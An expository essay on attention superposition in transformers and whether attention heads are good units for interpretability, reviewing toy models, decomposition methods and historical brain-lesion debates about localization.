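The first toy models of attention superposition used skip-trigrams, rules such as "if 'keep' came earlier and the current word is 'in', predict 'mind'". Elhage and colleagues had noticed that a single head confuses this rule with "keep … at bay" when it implements both. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) describes one-layer models trained on more of these incompatible rules than they had heads. The models spread each rule over at least two heads, and the researchers warned that studying a head in isolation could be misleading.

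Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) partly withdrew the interpretation. The team had worked out that two heads can handle a large number of such rules perfectly, as long as they all start with the same word:

1. Head 0 attends to the current word and predicts as if "keep" had appeared. At "in" it raises "mind", and at "at" it raises "bay".
2. Head 1 attends to "keep" if the text contains it, and then writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the current word and writes the exact opposite of head 0's output.

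The prediction stands if "keep" is present and is cancelled if it isn't. On this description, the layer performs two computations, a guess and a veto, and has two heads to perform them. The researchers were no longer sure that "superposition" was the right word. But in the trained models, each head handled a subset of the rules, so an analyst looking for one guessing head and one vetoing head would not have found them.

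The same problem arose in a later toy model, which had two heads and had to report which two of four signal tokens appeared in a sequence. There are ten possible answers, counting repeats. Each head attended to the signal token it ranked highest among those present. The first head ranked them 2, 3, 4, 1, and the second ranked them in the opposite order, 1, 4, 3, 2. If the sequence contained 3 and 4, the first head attended to 3. This meant that no 2 was present, so the head could raise the scores of 3-3, 3-4 and 3-1 but not 3-2. The second head attended to 4 and raised the scores of 4-4, 4-3 and 4-2. Both heads raised only the correct pair, so it scored highest.

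A commenter pointed out that one head could do the whole task by a simpler rule, even though the model appears to pack ten rules into two heads. The head would attend equally to every signal token, and each token would add 2 points to every mixed pair that contains it and 3 points to its own repeated pair. With 3 and 4 present, the pair 3-4 gets 4 points, 3-3 and 4-4 get 3 each, and every other pair gets at most 2. With 3 present twice, 3-3 gets 6 points and its nearest rivals get 4.

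The objection is right about superposition, because a task that fits in one head can't show that two heads were too few. But the one-head solution needs a head with at least four dimensions, and two heads of size 1 also learned the task perfectly, which is harder to dismiss. The larger heads used the two-head scheme too, although one of them would have been enough, so the toy model is a good example of computation distributed across heads without a shortage of heads.

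Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) avoids the question of what counts as a rule by building the rules in. The researchers made up five "attentional features", each with a random attention pattern $A_i$ and its own OV circuit $M_i$, and trained a model to reproduce their joint output with two heads. The model could only choose how much of each rule went into each head. If the two numbers for rule $i$ form the vector $u_i$, then head $k$ has the pattern $\sum_i u_{ik} A_i$ and the OV circuit $\sum_j u_{jk} M_j$, and the two heads together compute

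$$\sum_i \sum_j (u_i \cdot u_j)\, A_i X M_j.$$

The terms with $i = j$ are the five rules. The others are interference, in which the layer attends where one rule attends but copies what another rule copies. Avoiding interference completely would require five vectors at right angles to one another, but a plane can contain only two. If the five vectors were spaced evenly around a circle, for example, each rule would interfere with its two neighbours at a strength of 0.31 and with the other two rules at −0.81.

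The trained model nevertheless stored the rules in a regular geometric arrangement, much like those found in toy networks that store more features than they have neurons. This was possible because the attention patterns and OV circuits were sparse, so most of the interference terms were usually zero, and because a final step set negative outputs to zero. Superposition tended not to appear when the OV circuits were dense.

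This is the clearest toy case of attention superposition, but the model isn't really an attention layer. It received the five patterns ready-made instead of computing them from queries and keys, and its blended patterns could contain negative weights, which no softmax can produce. (In Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, the same kind of blending serves to test for superposition in a real language model.)

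### Two regression tasks on three heads

In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, He, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary softmax heads, so their result is harder to dismiss. Each prompt contained 40 example inputs with their answers, followed by a new input. Each answer was a weighted sum of its input's features plus noise. The weights changed from prompt to prompt, so the model had to infer them from the examples.

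With a single task, the heads formed a pair. A positive head attended slightly more to examples that resembled the new input and added their answers. A negative head attended slightly more to examples that didn't, and subtracted theirs. Let $y_\ell$ be the answer to example $\ell$ out of $L$, and $s_\ell$ its similarity to the new input, measured from the average similarity. If the attention scores $\omega s_\ell$ are small and each head multiplies its output by $\mu$, the pair computes roughly

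$$\frac{\mu}{L}\sum_\ell y_\ell (1 + \omega s_\ell) - \frac{\mu}{L}\sum_\ell y_\ell (1 - \omega s_\ell) = \frac{2\mu\omega}{L}\sum_\ell y_\ell s_\ell.$$

A softmax adds some of the plain average of the answers to every head's output. Subtracting one head's output from the other's removes that average and leaves something close to one step of gradient descent, a standard way of fitting the weights. Deleting either head would halve the useful part and bring the average back.

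The researchers then gave the model two tasks at once. The input had six features. The first task used features 1 to 4, and the second used features 3 to 6. With four heads, each task got its own pair of heads, which ignored the features that task didn't need. With three heads, every head worked on both tasks. One head was positive for both tasks, one was negative for both, and the third was negative for the first task and positive for the second. The numbers below are invented, but they have the signs that He and colleagues found and meet the same conditions.

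| | Weight on features 1–2 | Weight on features 3–4 | Weight on features 5–6 | Writes to task 1 | Writes to task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Head 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Head 3 | −3 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 1 |

Each head contributes its weight on a feature times what it writes to task 1, and the sum of these contributions is how strongly task 1 uses that feature. For features 1 and 2 the sum is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. For features 5 and 6 it is 1 + 2 − 3 = 0, so task 1 correctly ignores them. Task 2 uses features 5 and 6 and ignores features 1 and 2, and both tasks use features 3 and 4 with a strength of 6. The three heads together therefore make the same predictions as two dedicated pairs, although no head in the table does anything that looks like one task.

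Deleting head 3 would not remove either task. Task 1 would use features 5 and 6 as strongly as features 1 and 2, with a strength of 3 each, and the same would happen to task 2. A researcher who saw only the ablation would have trouble guessing what head 3 did.

He et al. call this superposition. Each of the two tasks needs a positive and a negative part, so three heads have to carry four parts. They expect superposition whenever the number of heads is more than two but less than twice the number of tasks. However, they tested only this one case in that range, and the arrangement varied between runs. With only two heads, the model didn't use superposition. It used the same pair of heads for both tasks, with slightly more weight on the features the tasks shared, and its predictions were worse.

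### Independent factors, shared heads

Some computations need two heads, however many are available. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) uses text generated by a hidden process that moves between three states and tends to emit a different token in each. If $x$ is the chance of moving to each of the other two states, a token $n$ places back should influence the model's estimate of the current state in proportion to $(1-3x)^n$. At $x = 0.15$, the influence fades smoothly with distance, and a single head's attention follows the formula closely.

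When $x$ is greater than 1/3, the process changes state so often that a token is evidence against its own state one step later. At $x = 0.5$, the influence of the last three tokens is −0.5, 0.25 and −0.125. One head can't produce this pattern because attention weights can't be negative, and Piotrowski and colleagues found that single-head models predicted worse. Adding a second head fixed the problem. In the solution their equations give, one head covers the even distances, the other covers the odd ones, and the two write in opposite directions. This single computation is split across two heads because one head can't produce both signs, not because of superposition.

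*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* extends this approach to sequences generated jointly by several independent hidden factors. The trained transformers represent each factor in its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to the others. The factors need not have separate heads, because the prediction task constrains only the total that all the heads write to each subspace. A head may specialize in one factor, combine with other heads to handle one factor, or contribute to several. The outcome depends on how each factor's influence changes with distance, how many heads there are, and how training goes.

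A case of the third kind is easy to construct. Suppose the influence of one factor fades as 0.7, 0.49, 0.343, while that of another alternates in sign as −0.7, 0.49, −0.343. With three heads, the first factor could have one to itself and the second could have two, but two heads are enough if the factors share them.

| Distance back | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Head 2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.343 |
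| Factor 1 (head 1 plus head 2) | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.343 |
| Factor 2 (head 1 minus head 2) | −0.7 | 0.49 | −0.343 |

*Weights are relative; each head's OV circuit sets the overall scale.*

Each head's attention map shows a stripe at every second token, which matches neither factor. The paper therefore introduces *effective subspace attention*, which combines the heads' attention patterns with what each head's OV circuit writes to a given subspace. In the simplest case, where head $h$ just multiplies factor $f$ by a number $c_{h,f}$, this measure would be $\sum_h c_{h,f} A_h$, which gives the last two rows of the table. Those rows stay the same however the heads divide the computation.

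Factor 2 has its own subspace in the residual stream and can be read perfectly there, but a probe on head 1 would receive evidence from only half of the earlier tokens. Someone who monitored only the heads might conclude that the model has no clean representation of factor 2.

### Polysemantic without superposition

In these examples, heads share work because there are too few of them or because a single head can't do the job. A head can also be polysemantic because it has room for several jobs. Luger and colleagues explain this by comparing heads with neurons. A neuron in an MLP layer outputs one number, which the layer multiplies by one fixed direction. If the neuron is active for both Hebrew text and tax law, it writes the same direction in both cases, so later layers need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish the two. Superposition means spreading the two meanings over several neurons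 in this way.

A head, by contrast, can write each job's result in a different direction, as the line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 may do. For example, the OV circuit

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

could copy a year from some tokens into the first slot and a line break from others into the second, with no help from any other head.

The rule about neurons has an exception, described in the same Anthropic update as the five-rule toy. Researchers trained a one-layer model under a strong penalty that left very few neurons active at a time. One neuron was weakly active for personal pronouns and strongly active for the "m" in "diplomacy". No other neuron helped to distinguish the two, so the model used the strength of the activation. For example, when a neuron's activation $x$ is 1, 2 or 3, the highest of the scores $x$, $3x-3$ and $5x-8$ is the first, second or third respectively.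 The model was artificial and performed badly, so this may be rare in practice, but it shows that a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, at least for things that never occur together.

If there is no superposition, splitting a polysemantic head into several smaller heads should separate its jobs, and a monitor could read just the direction it needs. If there is superposition, an engineer has to analyse several heads together, because other heads do part of each job.

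### What carries over to language models

The toy models show that heads can share computations in all these ways, and that ordinary training can produce such arrangements on its own. So a head with a tidy attention pattern may have more than one function, and a layer with untidy patterns may still be computing something simple.

These toy models can't show how common any of this is in language models. The researchers chose the number of rules and heads, often to create a shortage of heads, and nobody knows how many attention computations a language model performs. Most of the toy models have a single layer, while a language model can also spread a computation over dozens of layers. The results also depend on the conditions, as the five-rule toy shows, and nobody knows how sparse the OV circuits of real attentional features are.

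Bushnaq and colleagues extracted components that span several heads, which is one hint that real models spread work across heads. But Luger and colleagues have no confirmed example of attention superposition in a large language model, and they doubt whether the toy models, including Anthropic's own, capture something that happens in real heads. They would count a behaviour as an example if it were hard to interpret in any one head but clear when several were viewed together. Earlier Anthropic work found heads that cooperate on line breaks, but these don't qualify because each makes sense by itself.

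## Decomposing trained attention layers into other units

If heads are the wrong units, researchers should be able to split a trained attention layer into better ones and compare those with the heads. They have tried learning new units from the layer's activations, splitting its weights, and looking for smaller parts inside a single head.

### Features of the layer's output

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) joined the outputs of all the heads in a layer into one vector, just before the output matrix, and trained an SAE to reconstruct it from a few learned directions. Each slice of the vector belongs to a known head, so they could split every learned direction by head and compare the norms of the slices. If the slice for head 1 has norm 3, the slice for head 2 has norm 1 and the rest are zero, they attribute 75%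 of the direction to head 1.

Some features came almost entirely from one head. In a two-layer model, a feature that predicts "board" by induction got 94% of its variation from a single induction head. Another feature, active inside questions that start with "Which", drew on three heads, each responsible for more than 10% of its variation. The percentages don't show whether the three heads each supply a different part of the evidence or all carry the same word forward.

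The researchers also examined the ten features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so the researchers estimated that about 90% of the heads do more than one job. That figure depends on how broadly one defines a job. For example, all ten features of one layer-5 head tracked the general context of the text, but the researchers counted the head as polysemantic because some of the contexts were unrelated. The evidence is firmer for head 2 in layer 10, which both copies digits and completes web addresses. Ablating it hurt performance on each task more than ablating any other head in the layer.

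In one case, the features made heads look like better units than before, by helping to show that two seemingly redundant heads have different jobs. Both are induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small. The features suggested that one of them performs induction mostly when at least two tokens match. To test this, the researchers took real examples of such matches and replaced the first of the two matching tokens. That head's average attention to the token that induction predicts fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other head's was still 0.43.

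Wang and colleagues had found that some heads in the name circuit signal the position of the first "John". Kissane and colleagues used the features to show that this signal mostly records whether the repeated name came before or after the word "and". When they patched in outputs from prompts that had different names and extra filler text but kept the same order around "and", 93% of the logit difference survived. When the prompts differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and", 43% survived.

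An SAE of this kind describes the layer's output but can't explain why the heads attend where they do. Kissane and colleagues left that question open.

### Thousands of narrow heads

In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to cover both halves by replacing the whole layer. Each layer of Pythia-160M has 12 heads of size 64. They trained about 6,000 units to reproduce each layer's output, with only 64 active on any token. Each unit can write in only one direction, and each group of 64 units shares a QK circuit as large as an ordinary head's. A group is therefore very similar to an ordinary head, except that few of its outputs can be active at once.

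The researchers then estimated how much each original head contributes to each unit and counted the fewest heads that together supply 90% of it.

| Original heads needed | Share of units |
|---|---|
| One | About half |
| Two | About a quarter |
| Three | About an eighth |
| More than three | About an eighth |

The main discussion reports that about 25% of the units are spread across multiple heads. That matches the share of units that need three or more heads. If two heads count as "multiple", the figure is half.

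A behaviour spread over two heads isn't necessarily hard to find. One unit, which continues patterns that lead to the word "you", is split almost evenly between two heads in layer 5. Both are induction heads, so a researcher who studied either one would know roughly what the unit does.

Even after heads are replaced with narrower units, one function can still be spread across several of them. He et al. also decomposed Llama-3.1-8B and examined the units it uses for the prompt "36+62=". One unit responds when the first number is from 27 to 43, another when it ends in 4, 5 or 6, and a third when it ends in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions, and another three units identify 62 in the same way.

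The replacement for Llama-3.1-8B also takes 512 million parameters per layer, or about 16 billion over 32 layers, which is twice the size of the model. Most of the units in both models are never active. A fair comparison with heads, which take no computation to find, has to include this overhead.

### What happens when each feature must use one head

The best quantitative evidence that units spread across heads comes from Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, who built what they call multi-token transcoders. These imitate a layer in three steps:

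1. Each feature reads the vector of every earlier token and becomes active to some degree $f_i(x_s)$ at token $s$.
2. The feature has its own attention pattern, which is a weighted combination of the patterns of the layer's existing heads. This moves its activity to the current token.
3. The feature writes its one output direction $d_i$ there.

If $u_{ih}$ is the weight that feature $i$ gives to head $h$, its output at token $t$ is

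$$\sum_s \Big(\sum_h u_{ih}\, A_h[t,s]\Big) f_i(x_s)\, d_i.$$

The patterns combine in the same way as in Anthropic's toy model with five rules and two heads. The researchers trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model, then trained a second version in which each feature could use only one head. At equal error, the second version usually needed two to four times as many active features as the first. Its features were also harder to interpret, and more of them linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

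This is decent evidence against the head as a unit, because it measures how much is lost by respecting the boundaries between heads. But the free version is more flexible, so it was bound to do at least as well if training worked. It can also do things that no head can, such as giving positive weight to the current token and negative weight to the previous one, which was a common type of feature. Part of the gap could come from this extra freedom. The researchers called the result only a "moderate update" towards attention superposition, and asked readers to treat all this work like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

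Jermyn and colleagues found signs that representations cross layers as well. They trained one SAE on the values of all the heads in layers 4 and 10 together, and compared it with separate SAEs for the two layers. The joint SAE needed roughly half as many active features for the same error. They consider this significant evidence for cross-layer representations, but it doesn't show that a computation is divided between the layers. If both layers copy the same name, for example, separate SAEs would each use a feature for it, while a joint SAE would need only one, so complete duplication would also halve the number. Duplication is quite plausible here, because the researchers chose layers 4 and 10 for their clear induction heads, the clearest in the model.

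### Splitting up the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues, a team led by the research company Goodfire, decomposed a model's weights instead of its activations. The query weights of all the heads in a layer form one large matrix, with a block of rows for each head. Their method, released in April 2026, writes each matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top.$$

Each piece adds $U_c$ to the queries in proportion to how strongly a token's vector points along one direction, $V_c$. Because $U_c$ has entries for every head, one piece can affect a single head or all of them.

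Suppose a layer has two heads whose queries are single numbers, and tokens have two features that rarely occur together. In the matrices below, each row is a head and each column is a feature.

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first split follows the heads, and a token with only the first feature needs both pieces. In the second split, a token with one feature needs only one piece. The method favors the second split because it is designed to find pieces such that only a few matter on any token.

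A second network estimates how important each piece is at every token. Removing the pieces it marks as unimportant, fully or partly and in any combination, must change the model's prediction very little. Training tests this with random combinations and with combinations chosen to change the prediction as much as possible. Without this requirement, the network could mark two pieces that cancel each other out as unimportant, because removing both has little effect even though removing only one changes the prediction.

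The team's 67-million-parameter model has six heads in each of its four layers. The decomposition used about 10,000 weight pieces, of which 205 mattered on an average token. Runs with between half and four times as many pieces available used about the same number. The transcoders trained for comparison kept finding more features as their dictionaries grew. This difference favours the weight pieces, because a model's real parts shouldn't depend on how many the researcher allowed for.

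No query or key piece was confined to one head. Bushnaq and colleagues rightly call this only weak evidence, because pieces span all the heads by default and training includes no incentive to confine them to one. A piece that had nearly all its effect in one head would still count as spread if it had small leftover weights in the others.

Their stronger evidence comes from previous-token attention in the second layer. One head there puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so researchers would normally call it the previous-token head, but several others in the layer attend there too. The team found one query piece and one key piece that matter on almost every token and interact most strongly at short distances. When they ablated the query piece, attention to recent tokens collapsed in all the heads that had strongly attended to them. Ablating any other query piece in the layer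 had no noticeable effect on this attention.

The ablation shows that one small piece of the weights controls a behaviour in several heads, which no study of a single head could have shown. But it changes all the heads at once, so it can't show whether they depend on one another. Weak evidence also suggests that the heads read mostly different information from the recent tokens. If so, they share a mechanism for attending one or two tokens back, but each copies different information. Deleting one head would then remove one kind of information and leave the rest, so the head would still be a reasonable unit for the OV circuit.

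The same query piece also works with a second key piece, which responds to punctuation, line breaks and similar boundaries. Most of the layer's heads are involved, but one attends to boundaries many tokens back and others only to recent ones. So heads that share a piece still aren't interchangeable.

A more specific behaviour was much more localized. One query piece matters mainly for verbs such as "is" and "seems" when they follow "it" or "there", as in "there is a problem". Its weights are largest in one head, smaller in a second and negligible in the other four. Previous-token attention may be an extreme case, since it's useful on nearly every token and in many heads.

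The decomposition is far from perfect. With only the pieces marked as important, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 8% to 12% of its training. The pieces held up reasonably well against a short search for damaging combinations, but a longer search found combinations that broke the model's predictions completely. In some decompositions, a piece did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether its input was strongly positive or strongly negative, so weight pieces can be polysemantic too.

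### Smaller units inside one head

A unit can also be smaller than a head. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking up a matrix, turns a head's QK circuit into a list of paired directions. The attention score between a query token $r$ and a key token $s$ is then

$$\text{score}(r,s) = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(r \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot s).$$

Each term is large only if the query token contains direction $u_k$ and the key token contains its partner $v_k$. The number $\sigma_k$ is the pair's strength. A head of size 64 has at most 64 such pairs, and finding them takes no training.

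In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) asked whether these pairs correspond to anything the model uses. They trained a head in a toy model to attend whenever one feature was in the query token and another was in the key token. The head's strongest pair of directions lined up with the two features. They also proved that this alignment must occur if the features are spread evenly in all directions, and showed that it occurs approximately under looser conditions.

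The features in real models are unknown, so the researchers tested the idea indirectly. If each pair matches a feature, a head that attends to a token because of a few features should need only a few pairs to do so. They studied heads from the name circuit in Pythia-160M and measured how far the score of the attended token exceeded the average of the others. One to four pairs typically accounted for the difference. In a related test, rotating the directions at random while keeping the same strengths removed the tendency for a few pairs to dominate, so that tendency isn't just a result of the head having a few strong pairs.

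The count of one to four probably makes attention look simpler than it is. It is the size of the smallest set of terms whose sum reaches the total, so it can leave out negative terms. If the terms are 5, 4, −3 and −2, the total is 4, and the count is one because the 5 alone reaches that total, even though all four terms affect the score. The test also covers only one simple task, and a head that needs two pairs to choose between names may use different pairs on other text.

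*Beyond Components* (2025) applies a similar decomposition to OV circuits and MLP layers as well. It describes separate directions within head 6 of layer 9 for separating meanings, tracking which person or thing is prominent, and starting a sequence. If directions like these can be changed independently, an engineer could edit one function of a polysemantic head without changing the others.

Analysing one head at a time can't reveal a computation spread over several. However, Franco and colleagues cite earlier evidence that some directions are nearly identical in multiple heads, as one would expect if heads share a piece like the one for previous-token attention. A second limitation is that singular vectors must be at right angles to each other, whether or not the model's features are. In the toy model, some features overlapped when a head had more features to track than dimensions.

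Luger and colleagues suggest a more direct test of whether a head contains separate units. Someone would split a head such as their line-width head into three heads with one behaviour each, then check that the three together reproduce the original.

### Has anyone confirmed attention superposition?

In 2025, Jermyn and colleagues wrote that they had become more confident that models have attention superposition, both across heads and across layers. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they had no confirmed example of it. Both groups work at Anthropic and share several authors, including Jermyn and Luger. The 2025 evidence is an average over thousands of features, whereas a confirmed example would have to be one specific behaviour.

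Luger and colleagues would also accept an attention version of a known result about neurons, in which a feature for Hebrew text was hidden in the weak activity of many neurons. In the attention version, a behaviour would be hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which appears to do something else when it is strongly active. That would be the worst case for anyone monitoring heads one at a time, because every head would seem unrelated to the behaviour.

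Much of the remaining disagreement comes from conflating distributed computation with superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues claim only that computation is distributed across heads, and their previous-token result doesn't require a layer to have more computations than heads. The restricted transcoders don't show whether there is superposition either, because tying each feature to one head would also worsen their fit in a layer that spread a few computations over many heads.

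He and colleagues claim superposition, and their numbers seem to support it: they find thousands of units in place of 12 heads, and half of those units are spread over at least two heads. But the number of units depends on how finely computations are distinguished. Their units for Pythia-160M include separate ones for induction on "ve", last names, abbreviations and Italian. If these are different computations, many computations share a few heads, which is superposition. But copying different words doesn't require different rules, so it seems better to count them as one copying computation spread over the model's five or so main induction heads, in which case there is no shortage of heads for induction.

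The methods also build in some of what they find.

| Method | How it treats attention patterns | What one unit can write | Can one unit span heads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-output SAE | Leaves them unexplained | One direction | Yes |
| Low-rank sparse attention | Learns new ones, shared by groups of units | One direction | Yes |
| Multi-token transcoder | Blends those of the existing heads | One direction | Yes |
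| Parameter decomposition | Splits query and key weights into rank-one pieces | One direction per piece | Yes |
| Singular vectors | Splits one head's QK circuit | One direction, if applied to the OV circuit | No |

The first four methods don't penalize a unit for using another head, so some of the spread across heads may be unnecessary. The multi-token transcoders are the only case here in which researchers measured how much worse the method does when units can't spread across heads. The last method has the opposite bias because it could not find a unit larger than a head.

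Model size probably matters too, but it isn't clear in which direction. Most of the evidence for spreading comes from small models. The Goodfire team's model has 24 heads, and He and colleagues reported the number of heads per unit only for Pythia-160M, although they also decomposed Llama-3.1-8B. Luger and colleagues studied Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model. A small model has fewer heads, which should make sharing more common. A large model has more heads but also learns many more behaviours, so sharing could be just as common there.

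### When the right unit is hard to describe

Even if researchers find the right units, they may not be able to say what those units do. Every method in the table builds its units from single directions, because a single direction is easy to interpret. It has one strength on each token, and a researcher can read the texts where that strength is highest. But a single job such as copying has a high rank, meaning it needs many directions, because its output to later layers must differ for each word it might copy.

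Methods that allow only one direction per unit have to split a job that needs several directions across several units. In their two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues found 586 features tied mainly to a single induction head, and at least 450 of these behaved like induction for one particular next token. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) reports the same problem in a toy model trained only on induction. Decomposing its weights produced very few components for most matrices but considerably more for the second layer's value weights, probably because these have to keep 128 possible tokens distinct.

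The matching (QK) side is even harder to decompose. When He et al. made their units' QK circuits smaller than those of the original heads, the reconstruction became much worse. Jermyn et al. tried to rebuild attention patterns from pairs of single directions and couldn't get an accurate match with a reasonable number of pairs. About 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the match they did get, however many other features they added. They have since switched to features with more dimensions.

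These units may have no natural size. Jermyn and colleagues expected to find two kinds of feature, narrow ones for simple word associations and broad ones for copying. But when they grouped features with similar attention patterns, the groups came in all sizes, with no gap between small and large. Luger and colleagues hope that most units will need only two to six dimensions, a size researchers have interpreted before, but they accept that some may need nearly as many as a whole head. Their answer-selection head could be one such case, and a list of 64 directions would describe it accurately without explaining what it does.

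Heads can therefore be better units than their replacements for broad tasks but worse for narrow ones. For detecting when a model is about to repeat a particular word, the feature for that word is more precise than an induction head that copies thousands of words. To stop the model from copying at all, an engineer would have to either find and disable hundreds of features or switch off a handful of induction heads and deal with the loss of whatever else those heads do.

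## What brain lesions did and did not show about localized function

For about two hundred years, neurologists have tried to learn what parts of the brain do by studying what happens when those parts are damaged or missing. They faced most of the problems that researchers now face with attention heads, including that one part can have several functions and that other parts can compensate for damage. They disagreed about localization, the claim that a function belongs to a particular part of a system.

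### Gall against Flourens

Franz Joseph Gall, a German physician who began lecturing on the brain in Vienna in the 1790s, divided the mind into 27 faculties, each with its own organ in the brain. He believed that stronger faculties had larger organs, which affected the shape of the skull. Eling and Finger (2019), in *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum*, describe his evidence for placing the reproductive instinct in the cerebellum, the smaller structure at the back of the brain. For example, stallions and bulls have thicker necks than castrated horses and cattle, and Gall took a thick neck as a sign of a large cerebellum. He collected many kinds of evidence, but he trusted skulls most and readily dismissed evidence that contradicted them.

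The French physiologist Pierre Flourens cut out parts of animals' brains, mostly in birds. A bird without its cerebellum could still move its legs and wings but couldn't coordinate them to walk or fly. An 1843 review of Flourens's *Experimental Researches on the Properties and Functions of the Nervous System* mentions a cock that had lost nearly half its cerebellum. It kept trying to mate with hens but failed because it couldn't coordinate its movements or keep its balance. This is good evidence against Gall's claim that the cerebellum was the source of the sexual instinct, although more than half of the cerebellum remained. Gall objected that ablation was too imprecise to support such conclusions. The reviewer suggested that the cerebellum might serve both sexual instinct and coordination, which would make it something like a polysemantic attention head.

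Flourens also believed in some localization, and gave separate functions to the nerves, the spinal cord, the medulla, the cerebellum and the cerebrum. But he found no divisions within the cerebrum, where Gall put 26 of his 27 organs. He wrote that when a lesion there removed one mental faculty it removed them all, and that when one came back they all did. So the two men disagreed mainly about how small the units are. A large cut in a small brain, followed by a crude test of behaviour, would give Flourens's result whether or not the cerebrum has specialized regions.

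Friedrich Goltz and David Ferrier debated localization again in 1881. Goltz had destroyed large areas of animals' brains with a jet of water, according to *Recent Results of Experiments upon the Brains of Animals* (1882). Damage to one side temporarily paralysed half of the body, while damage to both sides permanently dulled the senses without abolishing any of them. Ferrier reported very different results, and *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb* recounts that the debate seemed to be settled in favour of localization. That outcome left unexplained why Goltz's animals could move again.

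### What a symptom locates

A famous human case for localization dates from 1861, when the surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of Louis Victor Leborgne, who had been almost unable to speak, and found damage in the left frontal lobe, in what is now called Broca's area. *Network Neuroscience and the Adapted Mind* (Elimari and Lafargue, 2020) recounts that an early critic found patients who had similar trouble speaking without damage to this area, and others who spoke normally despite such damage. Generations of students have nonetheless learned to call it "the language area".

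More than a century later, researchers compared a three-dimensional reconstruction of Leborgne's lesion with an atlas of the fibres that connect brain regions. The lesion had damaged between 55% and 77% of each of three tracts that link Broca's area to other regions. Elimari and Lafargue conclude that Leborgne lost his speech because of these broken connections, not because of a single lesion in Broca's area. But the lesion damaged both Broca's area and its connections, so his case can't show which damage mattered. Studying more patients only partly solves this problem, because strokes follow the blood vessels and tend to damage the same regions together. *Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference* points out that this can lead researchers to link a region to a deficit that damage elsewhere caused.

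The English neurologist John Hughlings Jackson warned that "localization of a symptom is not localization of a function" (quoted in Nazarova and Blagovechtchenski, *Modern Brain Mapping*, 2015). A loss of speech may look the same whether the lesion destroyed tissue used to choose words, tissue that controlled the mouth, or fibres connecting two other regions.

Whether a patient appears to have lost an ability can also depend on the test. Kurt Goldstein, who treated brain-injured soldiers during the First World War, argued that patients might be able to say a word in conversation, in prayer or when swearing, but not when a doctor asked them to name a picture. Frisch (2014), in *How cognitive neuroscience could be more biological*, applies the same point to modern experiments, where the location of an effect is not necessarily the location of a function.

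The Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria defined function differently, as *Systemic neuropsychology* (Guiral, 2026) explains. He saw a psychological function as a task that a person accomplishes using a network of specialized structures. On this view, it is pointless to look for the place where speech happens, but some smaller operation that speech requires may well have a specific location.

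### Lashley's rats

In the first half of the twentieth century, the American psychologist Karl Lashley removed different parts of the cortex from rats and tested the rats in mazes. He concluded that their performance depended on how much cortex he removed, not on where he removed it (Ptak, Doganci and Bourgeois, 2021, *From Action to Cognition*). His conclusion combines mass action, the idea that the loss grows with the amount of tissue removed, with equipotentiality, the idea that any intact part of the cortex can take over the function of any other.

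Mass action doesn't imply equipotentiality. Suppose a rat uses ten equally useful cues to find its way, such as smell, touch and the light from a window, and a different brain region handles each one. Removing any three regions would reduce its performance by 30%. The loss would depend only on how many regions were removed, as mass action predicts, even though no region could replace another. A researcher would have to test the cues one at a time to discover the specialization. Similarly, an average benchmark score can fail to show that a model has lost specialized heads.

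The evidence for mass action wasn't secure either. Thomas later reanalysed some of Lashley's data and found that damage to the parietal cortex affected maze performance regardless of the lesion's size. Equipotentiality has held up less well than mass action. Elimari and Lafargue note that when people recover from a brain injury, the tissue that takes over is usually next to the lesion, elsewhere in the same network, or in the matching place on the other side of the brain, rather than just any intact tissue.

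### Double dissociation

A single deficit is weak evidence that the damaged area is specialized, because the impaired task may be harder than the spared ones. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to area A impairs task 1 and spares task 2, and damage to area B does the reverse. In the standard example, damage to Broca's area impairs producing speech, while damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding it. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* (Ramminger, Peper and Wendt, 2023) also uses this example.

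The table shows how often a system gave the correct past tense for regular verbs, such as "liked", and for exceptions, such as "went".

| | Regular verbs | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100% | 100% |
| Damage A | 75% | 22% |
| Damage B | 38% | 97% |

The obvious explanation for damage A alone is that exceptions are harder, so any damage affects them first. Damage B rules this out, because it impairs the regular verbs and leaves the exceptions almost untouched. Together, the two results suggest, but do not prove, that the system has one module for the rule and another for the exceptions.

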